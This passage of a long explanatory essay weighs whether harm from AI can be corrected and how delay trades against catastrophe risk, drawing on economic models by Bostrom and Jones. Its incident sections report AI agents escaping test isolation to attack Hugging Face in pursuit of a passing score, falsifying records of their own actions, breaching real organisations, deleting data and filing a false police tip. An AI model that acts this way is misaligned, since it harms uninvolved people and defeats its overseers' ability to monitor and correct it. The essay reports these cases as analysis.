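They acknowledge the argument's weak point, which is that someone has to do this work. They describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming and doubt that it can coordinate so many agencies. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. Their claim that people could correct most harm from AI therefore depends partly on governments preparing for it.

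A LessWrong essay, *AI is not normal technology*, agrees that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier invention. That may be true, but a large change isn't necessarily irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor make two other claims in the guide that are easier to test. They write that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that keeping AI under control, even if its goals are wrong, "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

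### Copies, speed and loss of control

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has a file of these weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer who has published a model's weights, or lost them to a thief, cannot recall them as a car maker recalls a faulty car, because the file can be copied and deleting one copy leaves all the others.

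Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and add that models with public weights are only months behind the best private ones. They conclude that restricting AI companies would gain a few months at most, so society should focus on defences. Many safety advocates start from the same fact and conclude that nobody should build or release a sufficiently dangerous model. Which conclusion is better depends on the defence available. Fixing a flaw in a program protects it from every copy of a model that would have exploited that flaw, so people can limit the harm without recalling the copies. Without an adequate defence, the copies remain dangerous as long as anyone keeps them.

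AI systems can also do damage faster than institutions respond. Thousands of copies of a system can run overnight and share their results, while an agency may need days just to pass a warning to the right person.

In the worst case, people could lose the ability to correct harm from AI. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to cause this. Such a system could hide the harm, blame someone else for it and prevent its own shutdown, so every stage of correction could fail at once.

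Until recently, there was fairly good evidence that existing systems could not do this. Before the events of July 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, collected cases of misbehaviour in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The agents had not effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence in any of these cases, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. METR also judged that agents were far from able to keep unauthorised copies of themselves running if people made a determined effort to shut them down.

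### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They had misunderstood the program, and the attack did not improve their scores.

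Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack and that Hugging Face had used its own AI to detect and analyse it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of defence.

OpenAI took much longer. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, nearly eight weeks before the company understood what was happening. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the people who ordered the repair did not know how significant the agents' communication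 was.

Tracing the attack to OpenAI depended partly on luck. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July without realising that its own agents were responsible. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

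Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was happening. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR could not find out why so many ended at once. Other agents then broke into OpenAI's own systems, gained administrator control of part of its cloud infrastructure, and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July, which it could do because the agents were running on computers it controlled.

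Most of the damage was repairable. The agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, but Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the models and data it offers to the public. The two companies could replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers, but they could not make copied private data secret again.

METR's earlier reassurance is out of date, because METR found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. They did so because they expected the scoring program to read those records. They had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records METR examined. Developers rely mainly on these records to find out what agents have done.

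METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents, and did not have a complete record of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions.

### Breaches that went unnoticed for months

The other incidents of 2026 were smaller, but people took longer to discover them:

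| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own monitoring |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| Three Anthropic breaches | From April | 24 July | Two of the three victims had not noticed before Anthropic told them on 27 July |
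| Fourth Anthropic breach | January | August | Anthropic has since notified those affected |

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, but waited until 10 September to email a public address at Services Australia, the agency responsible. The agency's security staff opened the email about 36 hours later, 84 days after the breach. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

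OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. But its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have become known without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

The 84 days include two failures. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for almost eight weeks, then knew for four weeks and said nothing because it wanted more facts first. Finding such incidents is expensive. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search its old records, and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A legal duty to report quickly could shorten the second delay but would do little about the first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) says that OpenAI would support mandatory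 reporting and now promises to notify victims immediately.

Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations only because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. The models had mistaken the organisations' systems for part of the test. One deleted a business's records, and another released harmful software that real computers installed. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

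Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other laboratories to search their records too. Anthropic's own first search had missed a fourth breach, from January, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, examined 9.2 million more closely, and identified the same four incidents. The evidence was already in its files, and people found most of it within a day of looking. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not answered the question of whether anyone had seen anything unusual before 23 July.

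Manifold Security, which sells protection against rogue AI agents, listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The true delay may be longer, because the list omits incidents that nobody has discovered or disclosed. OpenAI, for example, did not tell the public that its agents had taken over a German wiki until reporters exposed it, and according to Fortune (2026), it did not say when it had learned of the incident. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI admitted that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents.

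### Incidents since October

Later cases suggest that discovery may be getting faster. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Epoch AI itself noticed them. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account based on other reports, says that the company Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Epoch AI set up a channel for the agents to message its staff and received 487 messages. On 18 November, within weeks of the incident, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, programs to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient.

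The harm has also spread beyond computer systems. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and submitted a federal form against instructions. If the police have already acted on a false accusation, retracting it may not fully repair the harm.

### Why both sides cite the same events

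People who think AI harm can be corrected could argue that the process worked in 2026. The known damage was limited, and no report describes a death. Hugging Face used AI to defend itself. OpenAI strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its agents and paused some training, Anthropic learned from OpenAI's disclosure, and Australia set up a task force. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that the causes included ignored alerts and badly isolated computers, which a company can fix through better management, without a scientific breakthrough.

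People who doubt that the harm is correctable can point out that these conditions were favourable. Two of the world's leading AI companies were testing the agents, with security experts on staff and detailed records, and still missed the breaches for weeks or months. Someone running a copied model on their own computers might keep no records. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, so the training had probably encouraged the behaviour OpenAI was trying to prevent.

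The systems were being tested, which supports both readings. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for its tests, so the agents behaved worse than a product sold to the public probably would. But the attack counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise at deployment, because OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. That model had not gone through any of the slow steps between invention and ordinary use that are supposed to give people time to react. The claim that control is not particularly hard also looks weaker, although the incident does not show that control is impossible.

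These events are good evidence that people can correct a limited intrusion by agents running on a developer's own computers, but much weaker evidence about a system that could run elsewhere and resist being shut down. As far as METR could tell, the agents in July were pursuing a passing score and no longer-term goal. Some tampered with their records, but OpenAI could still end their runs. One of METR's investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning and thought it might be the last warning people get.

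How strongly governments respond to a disaster may depend on whom people blame as well as on how much harm it does. A LessWrong post, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, compares the Three Mile Island accident with Covid-19. The accident is not conclusively known to have killed anyone, yet American regulators made new reactors uneconomical. Covid killed millions, and governments did much less to prevent another pandemic. The post attributes the difference to blame, since people could hold an industry responsible for the accident but saw the pandemic as natural. Commenters replied that experts might argue for years about whether AI had caused a particular disaster, and that frightened legislators might ban useful safety research by mistake. There is a precedent for such a mistake in American nuclear regulation, which probably caused deaths by prolonging the use of coal.

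### Whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory

In most of the 2026 breaches, late discovery did not greatly increase the damage. Discovering an engineered virus late would greatly increase it, because infections can double within days and deaths are irreversible. Whether harm from AI can be corrected therefore depends largely on whether AI can help untrained people make such a virus.

Hong and colleagues tested part of this question in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks resembling steps in virus research. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

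The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that practical skill is a real obstacle. But so few people succeeded that the trial cannot rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. It also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who already have the skills the novices lacked. The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

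### Estimates of catastrophe

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ enormously:

| Who | Estimate | Outcome and period |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, in a 2022 tournament | 0.38% (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% (median) | The same |
| AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey | 5% (median) | Extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of human power |
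| Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| People at a 2026 meeting on existential risk | 25% (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost certain | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |

These figures are answers to different questions, and some come from groups whose members joined because they were already worried. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability. The tournament and the AI Impacts survey took place before the incidents of 2026, so participants might answer differently now. Even the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years.

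Part of the disagreement may come from multiplying several uncertain judgements. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone builds a system capable of escaping control, that its goals conflict with human survival, that tests miss this, and that nobody can stop it afterwards. If one person's probability is three times another's at each of these four steps, their final estimates will differ by a factor of 81. The median estimate at the 2026 meeting was about 66 times the superforecasters' median.

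## How delay is weighed against the risk of catastrophe

Two people who agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about how much progress to give up to avoid it. They first need to know whether a rule would set society back once or slow its progress permanently.

Suppose income per person normally grows by 2% a year. If growth stops for ten years and then resumes, income will be 18% lower at every later date, since 1/1.02^10 is about 0.82. The society stays ten years behind. If growth instead slows permanently to 1.5%, the society falls another year behind every four years, and its income is 39% lower after a century and 63% lower after two. For about the first 40 years, though, income is lower under the ten-year halt than under the permanent slowdown.

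### Whether rules delay progress or slow it

If a regulator takes five years to approve each new drug, patients are always five years behind the laboratories, but medicine can improve as fast as before. A rule slows growth when it prevents inventions rather than just delaying them, as Aghion and colleagues estimated for the French duties. Prior approval can both delay inventions and prevent them, because its expense discourages some firms from trying.

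A ban on AGI is harder to classify, because the loss depends on what AGI would have done and on whether the ban ever ends. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, reviewed the arguments about whether AI that could replace most human labour would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. They considered nine objections, including regulation, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. But they listed the strength of the regulatory response among the main open questions.

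A country growing at 30% a year would be 14 times as rich after ten years, while a neighbour growing at 2% would be 1.2 times as rich. The neighbour's government would be under great pressure to lift its ban. If every country waited ten years, income would then be about 91% lower than it would have been without the wait, and would stay that far behind for as long as the boom lasted. But the world would reach each level of income only about nine years later.

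Jeffrey Heninger, whose essay for AI Impacts imagined the forecaster of 1978, thinks governments could stop AI for a long time without a disaster or a dictatorship. He points out that innovation in an industry usually happens in one or a few cities. These clusters are hard to build, and when regulation destroys one, it seldom reappears abroad. Copying a finished technology is much easier, so rules prevent inventions more readily than they stop existing ones from spreading. Opposition has stopped even research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), although no law explicitly forbids it. As a worrying counterexample, he notes that the Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons and kept developing them.

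Heninger was answering people who think a world without AI would be terrible. The blogger Scott Alexander, for instance, estimated a more than 50% chance of death or severe decline within a century without AI, and about a 20% chance of extinction from AI. Someone who believed both figures might reasonably choose AI. Heninger considers the first figure far too high because other industries would keep improving people's lives.

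His precedents are good evidence that stopping one technology need not stop the rest. They are weaker evidence that a pause would end, because nobody planned the long halt in American reactor building or set a date for its end. Most of his examples lasted about 50 years, and he admits there is much less evidence about 1,000. Few of the technologies he lists had as many paying customers as AI, and he acknowledges that AI is unusually easy to copy. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which would help governments enforce a ban.

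### Ten million years for one percentage point

Permanently slower growth looks less serious over the very long run, because no economy can grow at 2% forever. After 3,000 years at that rate, it would be more than 10^25 times its original size. If the ceiling were a million times today's income, an economy growing at 2% would reach it in about 700 years, and one growing at 1.5% in about 930. The slower growth would therefore delay reaching the ceiling by about 230 years, which is short for a civilization that might last millions of years.

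In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) compared the loss from delay with the loss from extinction. He assumed that our local supercluster of galaxies has 10^13 stars and that about ten billion people could live around each. On these assumptions, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, because a delay loses only a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction loses all of it.

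If the future would last L years and every year is equally valuable, a delay of d years loses a fraction d/L of its value. Cutting the risk of extinction by Δ gains a fraction of at least Δ, so the delay is worthwhile if d is less than Δ × L. If the future would last one billion years and the risk falls by one percentage point, any delay shorter than 10 million years is worthwhile, in line with Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years".

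The result compares the sizes of two losses and is not a plan to wait that long. A society with a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes would have practically no chance of surviving 10 million years. The comparison also holds only if people value distant generations as much as their own. Someone who values each year 1% less than the year before would accept a delay of only about one year for the same gain in safety. But at that rate, a person living 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/23,000 of a person today, which many philosophers find impossible to defend.

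In the same paper, Bostrom considered a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist no matter what anyone does. On this view, extinction is bad because each living person would lose about 40 years of life, a terrible loss but comparable to those from poverty and disease. If there is even a 1% chance that people alive today could live to enjoy the enormous benefits of future technology, speed becomes important too, because older people will die before a delayed technology arrives.

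### How much risk faster growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for higher consumption. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by a rate g for every year that people use it, and each year of use has a chance δ of killing everyone. They should stop when

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the annual risk is 1%, g/δ is 10. People should then use AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, and they should never start.

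How soon v reaches 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same benefit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. With γ at 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

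In his second model, AI carries a single risk of extinction at the start, and Jones calculated the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people live 100 years on average:

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption unlimited | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

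The second row shows why even unlimited wealth may not justify much risk. When γ is 2, life without AI is worth 325 in the model's units, and life with unlimited consumption is worth 350. AI could therefore add at most 25, or 7.1% of 350. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so halving the death rate makes a much larger risk acceptable.

The same model can compare a delay with slower growth. If γ is 2, growing at 1.5% forever instead of 2% is about as bad as a 1.1% chance of extinction, and a ten-year halt is about as bad as a 1.4% chance. If γ is 1, the figures are roughly 3.6% and 2.6%. A rule that slowed the whole economy this much to remove a 0.1% risk would therefore be a mistake, but a rule that removed a 5% risk would be worth having in all four cases.

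Jones calls his values for the annual risk "completely made up" and offers the models as a way to see what matters. He also treats a 10% chance of killing everyone as no worse than the certain death of a random tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, and he acknowledges that their view could lower the acceptable risks.

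In his second model, caring more about the future can favour either caution or risk. As people give more weight to later generations, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but it can rise above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because all those generations would live longer too. The higher figure assumes that a society must use AI now or never. If it could wait until AI was safer, later generations could have both the longer lives and a better chance of existing. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover such a pause. Corrected code, released in August 2025, showed that pausing is best in some cases.

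### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Jones assumes that a society without AI faces no threat of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, share MacAskill's premise that technological stagnation is also risky, because some dangerous technology already exists.

*Hazard* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In a simple version of their argument, the hazard h depends on the level of technology A. If technology grows at a rate g, a society takes time dA/(gA) to rise from A to A + dA, so the total hazard is the integral of h(A)/(gA) over the levels it passes through. Doubling g halves that total. For example, a society that takes 200 years to get through a dangerous period with a hazard of 0.1% a year has an 82% chance of surviving it. At twice the speed, the period lasts 100 years and the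 chance of surviving it is 90%.

Growth may also make people more willing to pay for safety. A richer society loses less by giving up some consumption and has a more valuable future to protect, as Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) explain in another version of their paper. Risk could then rise at first and later fall, as pollution has in many countries that industrialised. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, so below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

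This argument is the best theoretical support for critics of regulation because it concerns survival, which is what safety advocates want to protect. But it applies mainly to dangers that last as long as a society stays at a certain level of technology. Suppose instead that each new technology has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe when people first use it. Inventing faster would not reduce the total risk, and would increase it if haste made people less careful.

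In 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also limited the claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up protective technologies along with dangerous ones. Their argument supports looser rules on housing, energy or ordinary medicine much better than it supports speeding up AI alone. In an early version, Aschenbrenner warned that if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy while research becomes harder, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

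A richer society may still not choose safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of the early version, a commenter objected that countries, rich or poor, develop dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. Wealth would then reduce the risk only if governments also trusted each other enough to limit such weapons.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the case he raised in 2003, in which only existing people count. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe for the people in it.

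He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence that went well would provide medicine to keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

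which is true if x is below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

This calculation offers a choice only between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Waiting costs lives, because 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit, but it improves the chances of those who survive. In the formula, m₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk from launching today, and r is the rate at which that risk falls. The best delay is

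t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. It gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
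| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 10 years | 4.8 years |

Each yearly reduction is a percentage of the remaining risk, so a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year is 45% after the first year. Very slow safety progress often favours launching at once, because people would die waiting for little extra safety. Very fast progress favours a short wait, because the work is soon done. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow to moderate.

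In the middle case, where the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay on this view is 9.4 years. About 21% of the people alive today would die during the wait, and the risk at launch would still be 19%. Each person's chance of reaching the long life would be about 64%, compared with 50% if the launch were immediate.

Bostrom tests several changes to the assumptions. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best delay in the middle case rises to 11.3 years, because much of the long life lies far in the future. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. However good that life might be, the best delay never falls below about 3.6 years, because people still want a good chance of reaching it. He also finds that people who dislike gambling with their lives should wait longer, though not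 dramatically longer.

The best time to launch also depends on how long a person expects to live. With the same risk and rate of progress, someone who expects to live five more years would do best with an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose.

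### A short pause at the end

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. In a more detailed model, Bostrom divides the time before launch into a period when AGI does not yet exist and a second when developers have it but have not deployed it widely. He expects very rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months of the second period, because researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them. He expects progress to stay fairly fast for about another year and then slow.

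In many versions of this model, it is best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions, it is even worth speeding up development to reach the productive pause period sooner. Testing during the pause also lets a developer launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, provided that someone has the power to stop the launch.

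Bostrom also explains how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. A swimmer who dreads cold water may decide to go in a minute later, then do the same a minute after that. Similarly, if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. A ten-year delay could then become permanent, and the benefits of AGI, including growth, would be lost. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one country or international body controlled the timing.

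Bostrom presents the calculation as only a partial answer. In the paper, he leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also told readers he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but said it might be part of a better one.

### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects that disclaimer. He writes that Bostrom is responsible for which question he chose to study first, since policymakers may use the result long before Bostrom publishes the rest. Häggström especially worries that the heads of AI companies will use it to justify moving faster. The new paper also leaves out possible future people, although Bostrom had spent much of his career arguing that their enormous number makes preventing extinction so important.

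Häggström's second objection is that the model measures how long and how well people live but leaves out most of what they want. He thinks most ordinary people would refuse a lifespan of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

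Bostrom does not seem to have replied directly to Häggström, but he has answered similar criticism from others. He argues that the effects of people's concern for each other roughly cancel out, because old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want to hurry for their grandparents'. He agrees that people may also want humanity to continue, but says this belongs in a separate analysis. He adds that governments already do more for their present citizens than for distant generations, and spend far less on climate change or nuclear waste than on services for people alive now.

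That last reply shows that people do not give future generations equal weight, but they may still give them some, and even a little makes a large difference. One reader suggested supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. In the middle case, this would raise the delay from 9.4 years to almost 20 and lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

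Häggström's point about consent is also strong, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even if the operation would increase the patient's life expectancy. He is less fair when he highlights a case in which Bostrom's calculations favour launching immediately despite a 95% risk. The basic formula gives this result only if waiting would reduce the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, in which case delay would achieve almost nothing.

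Another reader noticed a problem in a footnote, where Bostrom says the risk can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the 97% threshold would allow killing nearly 97% of humanity for certain so that the rest could live 1,400 years. Few people would accept this, even though the average lifespan would rise. A higher average life expectancy is therefore not enough to justify such a decision, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

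### Whether medicine could advance without superintelligence

The case for hurrying also assumes that medicine will not extend life much without superintelligence. Several readers complained that Bostrom examined the alternative only as a variation and never estimated how likely it was. If medicine alone raised life expectancy to 200 years, the best delay in the middle case would be 24 years instead of 9.4.

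Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would justify a much longer wait, even if people only knew they were coming. If people were confident that the death rate from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. But he told his critics that progress against ageing has been slow and that making treatments available worldwide would take time. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, and he gives this as another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

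He may be right that progress is slow, but he needs to estimate how likely a breakthrough is, since even a moderate chance of one would lengthen the optimal delay in his model. Critics of medical regulation and supporters of an AI pause also have a common interest here, because if looser rules brought good treatments to patients sooner, fewer people would die while the world waited for safer AI.

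### The three inputs that matter most

Someone who counts all future generations equally can use a similar formula. Ordinary deaths then hardly affect the timing, because new people replace those who die. The main danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. If that danger is h a year, successful superintelligence would remove it, and the risk from AI falls at a proportional rate of r a year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to h/(h + r). Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that balances the two risks in a similar way.

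The table below puts the risk from other dangers at 0.1% a year, as in Denkenberger's example. The initial risks are the superforecasters' estimate, the median among AI researchers, the median at the 2026 meeting on existential risk, and 95% to represent near certainty. The first three are estimates of the risk over many years rather than the risk of launching superintelligence today, so the delays are only illustrations.

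| Risk if launched today | Existing people only, risk falls 1% a year | Existing people only, 10% a year | All generations, 1% a year | All generations, 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | None | None | None | None |
| 5% | None | None | None | 16 years |
| 25% | None | 2.8 years | 101 years | 31 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 234 years | 44 years |

If the risk is as low as the superforecasters thought, both moral views favour launching at once, so people who think it is that low may agree on policy even if they disagree about future generations. If the risk is 25%, the two views can differ by a century on when to launch. People with the same moral view may also disagree on policy if one of them thinks waiting would make AI much safer.

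The rate at which waiting reduces the risk is probably the least certain of the three inputs. Many experts have estimated in surveys how likely a catastrophe is, but a single probability does not show how much ten more years of research would lower it. The rate also depends on what happens during the wait. If developers stop training larger models but nobody pays for more safety research, the risk may hardly fall.

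Bostrom's preference for a late pause relies on researchers learning quickly once they have the real system. They might learn very little if the system hid its goals during tests, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. If the risk then fell by only 1% a year, Bostrom's basic formula implies that someone who put the initial risk at 95% should wait about three decades, while someone who put it at 50% should not wait at all.

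## Whether rules can limit catastrophe and still allow experiments

Delay reduces risk only if people use the time to make AI safer, and it costs less if it affects only the projects that could do irreversible harm. One can therefore judge a rule by how many harmless trials it stops and which disasters it could prevent:

| Design | Harmless trials it stops | Disasters it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
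| Rules above a size or capability threshold | Few, because few firms build such models | Those that need a very advanced model |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Those whose premiums exceed their expected profit | Mainly those small enough for someone to compensate |
| Regulatory sandbox, which lets firms experiment within set limits | Few inside the limits, all beyond them | Those that need wide use or a large scale |
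| Any rule with an expiry date | The same as without the date, but for a shorter time | Those that would happen before the rule expires |
| Support for protective technology | None | Those for which a defence exists |

### Thresholds, insurance and defences

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards, reporting duties and perhaps licences only for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Nobody can reliably predict which models will have such abilities, so they suggested starting with models that need a very large amount of computation to train. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American firms build such systems, which would leave everyone else free to experiment as before.

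This kind of threshold misses dangerous small models. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery program to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would cover such specialised programs under separate rules. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 calculations today would need fewer than 4 × 10^24 in three years.

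A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely. But developers can test a model only once it exists, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. A model that hid its abilities might also pass the tests.

Compulsory insurance addresses Shavell's problem that a firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. The operator of each large American nuclear reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. A similar requirement would give AI developers a reason to make their riskiest projects safer. However, insurers have few past AI losses from which to calculate premiums, and no fund could pay for an existential catastrophe.

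The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy, in which courts would add punitive damages when a small harm could easily have been too large to insure. If an accident carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the developer might pay an extra $1 billion. The developer would have to pay after the near miss because courts might not be around to enforce payment after a catastrophe.

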